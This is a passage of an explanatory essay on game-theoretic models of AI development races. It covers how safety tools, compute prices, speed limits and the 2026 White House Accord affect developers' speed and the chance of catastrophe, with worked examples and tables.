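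*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar gap from a model in which a disaster ruins two developers at once. If the chance of success is 90% and each developer would lose 100 if ruined, the leading developer will deploy for any prize above about 11, ignoring the cost of investment. Including the other developer's loss would raise the threshold to about 22. The leader deploys too early even though it counts its own losses in full, and the calculation leaves out any harm to the public.

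A developer may also enter the valley unknowingly if it thinks the risk is 2% when it is really 10%. Guest and his co-authors add that a similar valley can appear before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous during training.

Guest and his co-authors propose licensing, which would let a regulator block releases that are too risky for society. They also propose a "windfall clause", under which a developer gives away profits above some very high level. If the developer in the example had to hand over \$15 billion of its \$20 billion gain to everyone else, it would release the system only if the risk were below about 6%, and everyone else would gain if the risk were below about 4%. The valley would narrow from 17 percentage points to less than two. They think measures like these could contain the problem enough to keep public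 support for safety research highly beneficial.

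## Two developers racing with shared safety knowledge

Trammell's lone developer speeds up because it values capability for its own sake. A developer in a race has a further reason to speed up, because doing so can keep a rival from winning the prize. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this situation in a 2022 working paper, *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*. Their safety-performance tradeoff model is the basis for Modeling Cooperation's story of a breakthrough that leaves AI systems as risky as before.

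### How competition can use up a breakthrough

In the model, each developer decides how much safety to give up for performance. It chooses a point on a curve that gives the highest performance a system can reach at each level of safety. Accepting more risk raises the chance of disaster, but if no disaster happens, the developer can expect a more capable system, which is more likely to beat the competition.

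After a safety breakthrough, a more powerful system that used to be too dangerous becomes tolerable, and whoever builds it gains on its rivals. The rivals also know about the breakthrough, so they do the same. In the end, the developers may be no further ahead of each other than before, and the risk from the extra performance may have cancelled out the entire safety gain.

As in Trammell's model, this does not apply to developers at their performance limit. For careful developers, who are far from the limit, Modeling Cooperation concludes that only the largest improvements are guaranteed to help. Better safety methods could also raise the limit by leading researchers to invent more powerful technologies. Modeling Cooperation expects some compensation in that case, but less than among careful developers.

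### A worked example

The following example is an illustration and is much simpler than the 2022 model. Two developers choose their speeds, $c_1$ and $c_2$, at the same time. Developer 1 wins with probability $c_1/(c_1+c_2)$. Their safety knowledge is $S_1$ and $S_2$, and the chance that both survive is

$$P = e^{-c_1/S_1 - c_2/S_2}$$

Winning and surviving is worth 1 to a developer, and anything else is worth 0. Developer 1 therefore maximises

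$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}\,e^{-c_1/S_1 - c_2/S_2}$$

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to $c_1$ to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{c_1} - \frac{1}{c_1+c_2} = \frac{1}{S_1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c_1}{S_1} = \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

The same steps for developer 2 give $c_2/S_2 = c_1/(c_1+c_2)$. Adding the two conditions,

$$\frac{c_1}{S_1} + \frac{c_2}{S_2} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P = e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

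Neither $S_1$ nor $S_2$ appears in the answer. Safety knowledge affects only the speeds, and dividing one condition by the other gives $c_2/c_1 = \sqrt{S_2/S_1}$.

Suppose both developers start with $S=2$, and developer 1 gives its rival a tool that raises $S_2$ to 8.

| Case | Giver's speed | Rival's speed | Rival's chance of winning | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gift | 1 | 1 | 50% | 37% |
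| After the gift, both adjust | 1.33 | 2.67 | 67% | 37% |
| After the gift, speeds capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 54% |
| Both get the tool and adjust | 4 | 4 | 50% | 37% |

With the speed cap, both developers are already going as fast as they can, so they keep the whole safety gain. Without it, they speed up enough to cancel the whole gain, so the offset share is 100%.

The rival's behaviour explains only part of that. The chance that the rival causes a disaster falls from 39% to 28%, but at unchanged speed it would have fallen to 12%. The offset share for the rival alone is therefore about 60%. The giver cancels the rest of the benefit by speeding up to keep pace, which raises its own chance of causing a disaster from 39% to 49%. Someone who studied only the rival would miss this increase and conclude that the gift had made the world safer.

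Sharing the tool also lowers the giver's chance of winning and surviving from 18% to 12%, so it has no selfish reason to share. If the giver could commit to its old speed, its chance would be slightly better, at 13%. The rival would then choose a speed of 2.37, and the chance of survival would rise to 45%. But the rival would have to believe the commitment, and the giver gains by breaking it once the rival has settled on a speed.

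The race causes all of the danger in the example. If both developers halved their original speeds, each would still have an even chance of winning, and survival would rise to 61%. They don't slow down, because if both did, each would gain by speeding up alone.

### Which assumptions produce the full offset

The result depends heavily on the rule for winning, in which only the ratio of the two speeds matters. If both developers have four times the safety knowledge and go four times as fast, their chances of winning and surviving are exactly what they were, so they face the same choice as before, with all speeds multiplied by four.

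Even if the developers cared more about survival, they would still offset the entire safety gain from a better tool (an offset share of 100%). If each also got a value of 0.5 from surviving, no matter who won, the chance of survival would be 61% instead of 37%, and it would stay at 61% after both received a better tool.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result by a different route. His players choose how much freedom to allow a technology such as AI. More freedom makes it stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold it destroys everyone, and only the loosest player's choice affects that risk. If the risk rises in proportion to freedom, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

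$$\left[1 + \frac{N^2}{N-1}\cdot\frac{1+\pi/N}{\alpha\pi}\right]^{-1}$$

$N$ is the number of players, $\pi$ is how much the most reckless player values winning compared with avoiding catastrophe, and $\alpha$ is how strongly the contest favours the stronger technology. With two players and a prize worth a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, the formula gives about 7% when $\alpha$ is 3 and 42% when it is 30. The danger of each unit of freedom doesn't appear in the formula, so a tool that halved that danger would lead the players to allow twice as much freedom, unless they reached the maximum first.

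Polborn's model also has an equilibrium in which every player abandons all restraint. Once a rival has done so, a player who holds back falls behind without making anyone safer. Players in this equilibrium have no restraint left to give up, so a safety tool would keep its full effect.

How risk grows with speed matters more than the overall level of risk. In the worked example, danger rises in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed, so that survival was $e^{-(c_1/S_1)^2-(c_2/S_2)^2}$, the developers would accept less risk and survival would be 61%, again whatever their safety knowledge. Trammell recommends tools that help most with moderately capable systems, and such tools change how risk grows with speed. If one raises both developers' $S$ from 2 to 8, but only at speeds up to 1, neither gains by going faster, and survival rises from 37% to 78%.

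As with a single developer, a large enough safety tool also helps if speed has an upper limit. If the limit is 2 and both developers' safety knowledge doubles from 2 to 4, they double their speeds and survival stays at 37%. If their knowledge rises to 8 instead, the limit keeps their speeds at 2 and survival rises to 61%.

### When total risk rises

Modeling Cooperation says a breakthrough can even increase total risk in the 2022 model, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

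The choice of formula affects the result. In a variant of the worked example, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the speeds instead of their ratio, so developer 1 wins with probability $1/(1+e^{c_2-c_1})$. Danger rises with the square of speed, so the probability of survival is $e^{-(c_1^2+c_2^2)/S}$. Each developer then chooses $c=S/4$. Doubling $S$ from 2 to 4 doubles both speeds from 0.5 to 1 and cuts survival from 78% to 61%. If the speeds had not changed, survival would have risen to 88%.

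The tool backfires here because being one unit faster is worth as much at high speed as at low speed. Under the ratio rule, a fixed lead matters less as both developers accelerate, so they have less incentive to speed up more. It isn't obvious which rule fits AI better. A six-month lead could matter more when systems are improving quickly, and neither formula captures that well.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe took the possibility that safety improvements could backfire more seriously in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models rival states that can deploy a technology before learning how to control its risks. They found that risk compensation will shrink or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when the states are not already using them.

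### Cheaper precautions or milder consequences

In the models so far, safety knowledge comes from outside, and the developers give up nothing to get it. In an older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), precautions slow a team down. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of precautions $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. The losing teams' carelessness does no harm because they never finish their AIs.

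The teams also have a level of enmity, $e$. At $e=0$ they don't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$. But it had a $1/n$ chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster by $\varepsilon$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

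$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,se = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. When there are two teams and $e=\mu=1$, each team chooses $s=1/2$ and the chance of disaster is 50%.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) interprets $\mu$ as the difficulty of building AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe, so a tool that makes precautions easier acts like an increase in $\mu$. If the tool halves the speed that teams lose to precautions, their score becomes $c-s/2$, which has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. In the two-team example, $s$ rises from 1/2 to 1 and the danger disappears. The teams lose the same amount of speed as before but get twice as much safety, so the offset share is zero.

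A tool could halve the chance of disaster at every level of precautions without changing how much those precautions slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider this case, but their model extends to it easily. If the teams kept $s=1/2$, the tool would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%. But skimping on precautions is now less dangerous and still helps a team win, so both teams drop their precautions entirely and the chance of disaster goes back to 50%. If $\mu$ is 1.6 instead of 1, the tool raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 50%.

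An automated safety test that takes a day instead of a week reduces the time an AI developer must spend on precautions. An emergency system that contains half of all serious failures, whether or not anybody ran the test, leaves a developer with less to lose by being careless. In this model, it is much better to give a rival the test than the emergency system.

Road-safety evidence gives some reason for doubt. Seat belts, which make crashes less deadly, seem to have changed driving less than antilock brakes did. But a driver wearing a belt still has other reasons to avoid crashing, while the teams in the model have only the disaster to fear.

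Sharing a safety tool may also reduce enmity between the rivals, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries for this purpose. In the example with two teams and $\mu=1$, halving the enmity $e$ has the same effect as halving the cost of precautions, and both teams choose complete safety. If sharing the tool built that much trust, the trust could do more good than the tool itself.

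Sharing safety knowledge could also reveal too much about each team's capabilities. In the model, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because the leader cuts precautions when it sees a close competitor. Developers that test each other's systems, as OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed, would probably learn something about who is ahead. Other models of AI races give different results. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a 2022 paper which found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

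### Compute prices and the safety tax

A safety tax is the extra resources needed to deploy an AI system that acts as people intend, compared with an equally capable system that doesn't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses the similar term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes away from development. A tool that lowers this tax resembles the quick safety test. Jensen and colleagues built a model in which developers can respond by changing how much they spend.

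Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, $X_p$, and safety, $X_s$. The results are

$$p = BX_p^{\beta}, \qquad s = AX_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta}$$

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its odds of not causing a disaster are $s$, so $s=9$ means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The constants $A$ and $B$ set how productive each kind of spending is, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly the results grow. When the safety tax $\theta$ is positive, stronger systems are harder to make safe. The tax could be zero or negative for a product like a self-driving car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it is both capable and safe.

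Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when computing power becomes cheaper for everyone. If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, the odds of safety change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. With $\alpha=\beta=1/2$, the odds rise by 19% if $\theta=1/2$ and fall by 16% if $\theta=3/2$. They found that identical developers become safer when computing power gets more expensive if and only if $\theta>\alpha/\beta$. They tested this and their other claims numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

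Nobody knows the real value of $\theta$. The paper cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved with size at similar rates. That is mildly encouraging, but those models were far weaker than the ones people worry about.

Jensen and colleagues varied the price of computing power, but a better safety tool would correspond to a higher $A$. For example, suppose two identical developers have $\alpha=\beta=1/2$ and $B=1$, and each would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. A unit of computing power costs 1% of the prize, and either developer can cause a disaster. $A$ starts at the value that gives an 81% chance of survival, then doubles for both developers.

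| Safety tax ($\theta$) | Survival at unchanged spending | Survival after they adjust | Safety spending | Performance spending | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 87.8% | −32% | +8% | 22% |
| 1 | 89.8% | 86.1% | −23% | +51% | 42% |

With no safety tax, stronger systems are no more dangerous, so the whole offset is crowding out. The developers cut their own safety spending by a third because they need less of it. When $\theta$ is 1, they cut safety spending by less but raise performance spending by half, which is risk compensation. The tool still helps in both cases. Unlike the developers in the worked example, these developers pay for performance, which limits how much of it they add.

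Subsidizing one developer can have different effects from giving every developer a safety tool. Jensen and colleagues found that a modest discount on computing power for one competitor can lower safety, but an enormous one can make disaster as unlikely as the giver wants. The other developers can no longer compete, so the recipient can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This assumes that the recipient wants performance only to win. If it also values a more powerful system for its own sake, it might keep pursuing performance after its rivals drop out. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of their paper, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety, and prefers discounts with conditions attached.

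### When the standard rises instead of the speed

Racing developers have more reason to raise their safety standards when they can't easily trade safety for speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a numerical example with three developers and an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the developers raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept capability research at 50%. Across the paper's tests of more productive safety research, the shift to capability research offset between 26% and 34% of the potential reduction in risk.

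The winner in that model depends on differences in arrival dates, much as under the rule that made a tool backfire above. The offset is probably smaller, though, because developers can do little to speed up. Raising capability research from 50% of computing power to the maximum of 95% shortens an 18-month race by only about three and a half months. Hurrying also leaves less time for safety research, and that loss is greater when the research is more productive. These figures describe an invented scenario, but the reasoning would apply to any developer whose progress depends on chips that haven't arrived or experiments that take months to run.

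In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the three developers would also speed up if they were forced to do more safety work. If each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, it would put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would be about 4% if the rule also held the developers to the slow speed that maximises their joint profit.

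A developer may also use part of its gain to improve safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if each further improvement in usefulness matters less to a developer, progress in capability makes it willing to devote more to safety. A better safety tool could have a similar effect, because the developer can reach the same usefulness at lower risk and may not want much more usefulness. The effect weakens as advances spread between companies, because a developer whose competitors have improved just as much is still under pressure to compete.

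Trager, in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, warns that developers may respond to a safety improvement by lowering their standards elsewhere, and argues that better verification can prevent this. Verification is harder than testing one's own system, because an outsider has to check claims about a system that somebody else controls. In the worked example, reliable verification would let the giver prove that it was keeping its promise to stay at its old speed. Without that proof, the promise would be worth nothing to the rival.

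In most of these models, developers receive a safety tool once and choose a speed once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety knowledge keeps growing and developers can change speed in response to each other. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

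## When safety progress makes developers slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* argues that some safety tools give two competing firms a reason to slow down, while others remove that reason. The paper was written soon after the heads of several AI companies had called for pacing AI development.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

The model has a safety threshold, which is the highest capability that current safety methods can handle. The threshold rises at a steady speed $g$, between 0 and 1. Each firm chooses how fast its capability grows, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). If either firm is above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster; otherwise there is no risk. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety methods catch up.

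A firm with capability $A_1$ and a rival at $A_2$ earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_1 - \beta A_2}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit, and $\beta$ measures how strongly its rival's capability lowers that profit. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead may race a little further but then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up. When both firms are at the threshold, they move with it at speed $g$. If they are level with each other but above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is so far behind that waiting would leave them worse off than racing.

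Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant $\lambda$. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ and no disaster can happen. If they race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$ but a disaster may end them. With a discount rate of $r$, the two options are worth

$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r + \lambda - (\alpha-\beta)}$$

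Pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger, which means

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing, and the left-hand side is the hazard they avoid.

### Two kinds of safety tool with opposite effects

A safety tool can change either side of this condition. A better test for hidden flaws might let developers safely build a stronger system, which would make the threshold rise faster. An emergency system that contains most failures lowers $\lambda$ because fewer cases of overreach end in disaster, but it doesn't make a stronger system safe to build.

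For example, let $\alpha-\beta$ be 0.10 and $r$ be 0.15, with all rates per year.

| Situation | $g$ | Hazard above the threshold | Hazard needed for pacing to pay | Value of pacing | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either tool | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Better tests raise the threshold faster | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| An emergency system then halves the hazard | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 11.1 | 12.5 |

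At first both firms earn more by racing. The better tests make pacing more profitable, because the firms can now grow at 60% of full speed without any danger. The emergency system makes racing more profitable again. Safety tools can therefore encourage pacing if they extend what firms can build safely, or racing if they soften the consequences of going beyond that.

If the firms follow the more profitable path each time, their chance of a disaster within ten years is 45% before either tool, falls to zero after the better tests, and rises to 26% after the emergency system is added. The offset share is undefined for both tools, because neither would have reduced the risk if the firms' behaviour had stayed the same. By the time the emergency system arrived, there was no risk left to reduce. The better tests removed the risk only because the firms decided to slow down. Firms that kept racing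 would still be above the threshold and face a hazard of 0.06.

The emergency system isn't always harmful. If the threshold still rose at 0.2, the firms would race with or without the system, and it would cut their ten-year risk from 45% to 26%, with an offset share of zero. As in Trammell's model of a single developer, softening the consequences is safest when developers have no restraint to give up.

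Many real tools probably do both. Dividing the condition by $1-g$ shows how to weigh the two effects:

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-g} \ge \alpha-\beta$$

The better tests halve $1-g$, from 0.8 to 0.4, and the emergency system halves $\lambda$. A single tool that did both would leave the ratio unchanged at 0.075, and the firms would keep racing. A tool encourages pacing only if it shrinks the gap between safety progress and full speed by a larger proportion than it shrinks the hazard.

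A single breakthrough can also help without changing $g$, by raising the threshold once. In the example with $g=0.6$ and a hazard of 0.06, level firms above the threshold do better to wait only if they are less than about 1.1 years of full-speed development past it. Firms two years past it would keep racing. If a breakthrough raised the threshold by one year of full-speed development, those same firms would do better to pause for 20 months and then pace.

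This assumes that the firms know where the threshold is. If they overestimate it, they will keep to a level that is above the safe one. With a constant hazard, they would then run the same risk each year as if they were racing. A test that gives false reassurance could therefore make developers look careful while leaving them in just as much danger.

### Why firms may race even when pacing pays more

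The condition compares two outcomes for the pair, but a firm can choose only its own speed. If its rival races regardless, slowing down costs it more, because it loses ground as well as growth. A leader at the threshold that paces against such a rival has profits that grow at $g\alpha-\beta$. Comparing this with racing gives a second, higher cutoff, and the two cutoffs divide the possible cases into three regions:

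- Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- Between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These cutoffs apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. If $\alpha$ is 0.20 in the example, the higher cutoff is 0.16 when $g$ is 0.2 and 0.08 when $g$ is 0.6. With a hazard of 0.06, the better tests therefore make pacing possible, but each firm would still race if it expected the other to. Ruling out racing would take a threshold that rose faster than 0.7.

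Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region in which one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival never stops racing, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down until the rival catches up, compared with 0.3448 by racing. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it makes racing the better reply. In this region, a safety tool may need to come with an agreement, or at least some sign that the rival will slow down too.

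If the hazard rises gradually above the threshold instead of jumping to a fixed level, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. Faster safety progress then makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms drift above the threshold more slowly, but it also lets pacing firms grow faster. The second effect is at least as strong as the first, so faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain.

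But fast safety progress alone doesn't always end a race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in a straight line, racing remains an equilibrium when the slope is shallow enough, however close $g$ gets to 1. With the numbers above, the slope is shallow enough when each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold adds no more than one percentage point to the annual hazard. Firms that outpace safety only slightly spend a long time in mild danger, so they have little to fear from racing. If the hazard is constant instead, crossing the threshold brings the full danger at once. The higher cutoff then shrinks to zero as $g$ approaches 1, so fast enough safety progress does rule out racing.

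Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. In one version of the model, a firm's new systems stay secret for a fixed period before it deploys them, so it can build up a lead before its rival notices. With $g=0.6$ and a hazard of 0.06, the firms can sustain pacing if this period is no longer than about seven years. If a softening tool cuts the hazard to 0.045, pacing still has a higher payoff than racing, but that limit falls to about 17 months. A softening tool can therefore weaken an agreement well before it makes racing more profitable. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased systems would shorten the period of secrecy and make pacing easier to sustain.

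Cooperation between firms isn't always safe either. For some parameter values, two firms that respond to each other's past behaviour can both earn more by taking turns racing than by pacing. Doing so crosses the threshold, so the extra profit comes with a risk of disaster that the public shares.

The model also takes safety progress as given. Neither firm does safety work of its own, so outside help can't replace any. The same threshold applies to both firms, so the model fits a published safety method better than one that a developer gives privately to a single rival.

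### A race without a safe level

Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three developers and assumes that no level of capability is completely safe. The developers start with half of their computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and the rest serving customers. Their computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, half of it from having dangerous systems in use and half from training stronger ones. Gan puts three-quarters of the cumulative hazard in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about the last three months of the 18-month climb.

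A year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the danger of every later system by 64%, so delay is valuable. Let $V$ be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if all $N$ developers take one month longer. A developer that delays alone achieves only $1/N$ of that reduction. It also receives its profits later, which costs it $r$, and has a worse chance of winning the commercial prize. It accepts the delay only if

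$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa(N-1)\pi}{N}$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how much a head start matters, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With $N=3$, $r=0.25\%$ a month, $\kappa=0.075$ and $\pi=0.5$, a racing developer will accept a month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delayed everyone equally, nobody's chance of winning would change, and a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough. The developers would then extend the 18 months to 69.

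The full results show that the developers' speed does respond to better safety research, but not always in the same direction.

| Productivity of safety research | Share of computing power in capability research | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if that share stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the baseline | 95% | 89% | 86% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 125% | 61% | 66% | 63% |
| 150% | 78% | 59% | 51% |
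| 200% | 95% | 44% | 32% |

When safety research is at least as productive as in the baseline, improving it makes the developers speed up. Doubling its productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe by 43 percentage points if their speed stayed the same. Because they speed up, the chance falls by only 31 points, so the extra speed cancels 29% of the potential reduction (the offset share).

From the first row to the second, developers respond to more productive safety research by slowing down. When safety research is slow, waiting achieves so little that they race at the maximum, putting 95% of their computing power into capability research. Raising safety research's productivity to the baseline makes waiting worthwhile, and they cut that share to 50%. The chance of catastrophe falls by 14 percentage points, compared with about 8 if they had stayed at 95%, so the offset share is about −80%.

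More productive safety research removes more danger in each month of delay, but it also leaves less danger to remove. The first effect is stronger when safety research is weak, and the second is stronger once the research is good. A developer that shares a research method with its rivals might therefore slow them down if the field is barely making progress and speed them up if it is advancing quickly. Nobody knows which is true of AI safety research today.

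The table doesn't show developers doing less safety work when they get a better method, because Gan fixes each developer's safety share at 5%. If developers did cut back, the offset would be larger. He fixes the share because developers in the model, unlike real companies that need the revenue, gain nothing from serving customers. If they could choose, they would move all the computing power they use to serve customers into safety.

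### More safety work or a limit on speed

Requiring every developer to put 25% of its computing power into safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to only 53.6%. Adding a common speed limit lowers it to 4.1%. Interpolating between the results in the table suggests that the safety requirement would have lowered the chance to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%, so the offset share is roughly a quarter. The speed limit alone would lower the chance to 5.8%, even if developers still spent only 5% of their computing power on safety.

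If one developer adopted the slow pace alone, its two rivals would cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what a common rule would achieve.

Sharing discoveries about capability would slow the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its findings at once, none could get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would bear the full increase in hazard that it caused. They would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that real publication comes late and is incomplete, and that foreign rivals would read it too. His result supports complete and immediate sharing among all competitors, not the release of an old model by one company.

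These percentages are only as reliable as their inputs, most of which are assumptions. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of developers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes from that example a 40% chance of catastrophe under stricter regulation and uses it to set how productive safety research is. Gan then assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research and chooses $\kappa$ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain that much speed, but it can't show that competition drives real developers.

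The comparison between rules is more useful than the individual percentages, which can change considerably with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain in percentage points. If the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of $\kappa$ makes the assumed 50% share an equilibrium. Developers also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't slow down when a rival does, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can.

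### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will also assess them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method.

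Gan applied his model to the Accord and concluded that it wouldn't slow the race. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so a developer would still demand the same 8.3-point reduction in hazard before accepting a month of delay. The audits could reduce risk by getting developers to do more safety work, but developers would offset some of that reduction by going faster. The Accord's text allows its commitments to be made law later, which would make them binding but still leave each developer free to choose its speed.

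Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The President's remarks at the signing also pointed towards more speed. IANS quotes him as saying that "you're probably not going to have a second place". He was talking about competition with China, but the same belief would matter among American companies. In Gan's model, doubling the weight of a head start raises capability research's share of computing power to 95% and the chance of catastrophe to 81%, while halving it lowers them to 8% and 49%.

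Gan's model can't show whether the audits themselves are useful, and it leaves out one way they might help. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can sustain pacing more easily when they can see each other's unreleased systems. An auditor could reassure firms by confirming that no company was secretly pulling ahead. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn nothing from them.

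A limit on risk would work differently from a limit on speed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines an AI Futures Project proposal to cap the existential risk each company may create per month, for example at 1%, as judged by outside assessors. In his model, complying with the cap takes at least 17.2 months, because halving the hazard once takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research. A better safety tool would let companies comply sooner.

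Under such a ceiling, a developer that always took as much risk as it was allowed would use any better safety tool to move faster. Its monthly risk would stay at 1%, so the offset share would appear to be 100%. But if the tool let the developer finish the dangerous period in 20 months instead of 30, its total risk would fall from 26% to 18%. Faster development would then be part of the benefit, as long as the assessors measured the risk correctly and the danger ended when the period did.

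## Leader or laggard, and gifts with conditions

A developer with a new safety tool can publish it, give it to one chosen rival, or offer it in return for a promise to slow down. Most models so far start with equally advanced competitors, so they are little help in choosing which rival should receive the tool. Robert Trager has co-written three papers, with different colleagues, that distinguish the leader from the laggard. One describes a bargain in which the laggard leaves the race in exchange for technical help.

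### When a laggard gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states compete to be the first to use a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a level of technical knowledge from one to three, which can rise by chance while it waits. At level three, the technology is completely safe. Below level three, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state at level two can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1. Losing the race reduces a state's utility by $e$, which represents the enmity between the two states and lies between 0 and 1.

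Suppose the leader, at level two, is deploying the weaker version. The laggard, at level one, could deploy something equally capable but less well understood. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt by either state settles the race, through victory or disaster. The chance of disaster is $\delta_0$ for the laggard's attempt and $\delta_1$ for the leader's. If neither state expects to learn more soon, the laggard gains by deploying when

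$$e(p-\delta_1) > \delta_0-\delta_1$$

The left side is what the laggard expects to lose by leaving the attempt to the leader. The right side is the extra danger if the laggard makes the attempt, which is larger when the tradeoff between safety and performance is severe. This simplifies the paper's model, but the same factors matter in both.

With $p=20\%$, $\delta_0=11\%$ and $\delta_1=1\%$, the laggard deploys only if enmity is above about 0.53. A laggard that is far behind has only primitive technology to deploy. If $p$ is 12%, it holds back unless enmity is above about 0.91.

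Now suppose somebody gives the laggard a tool that cuts $\delta_0$ from 11% to 6%.

| Enmity | $p$ | Laggard deploys before the gift? | After? | Chance the race ends in disaster, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | No | No | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 20% | No | Yes | 5% | 17.5% |
| 0.7 | 20% | Yes | Yes | 30% | 17.5% |
| 0.7 | 12% | No | Yes | 8% | 29% |

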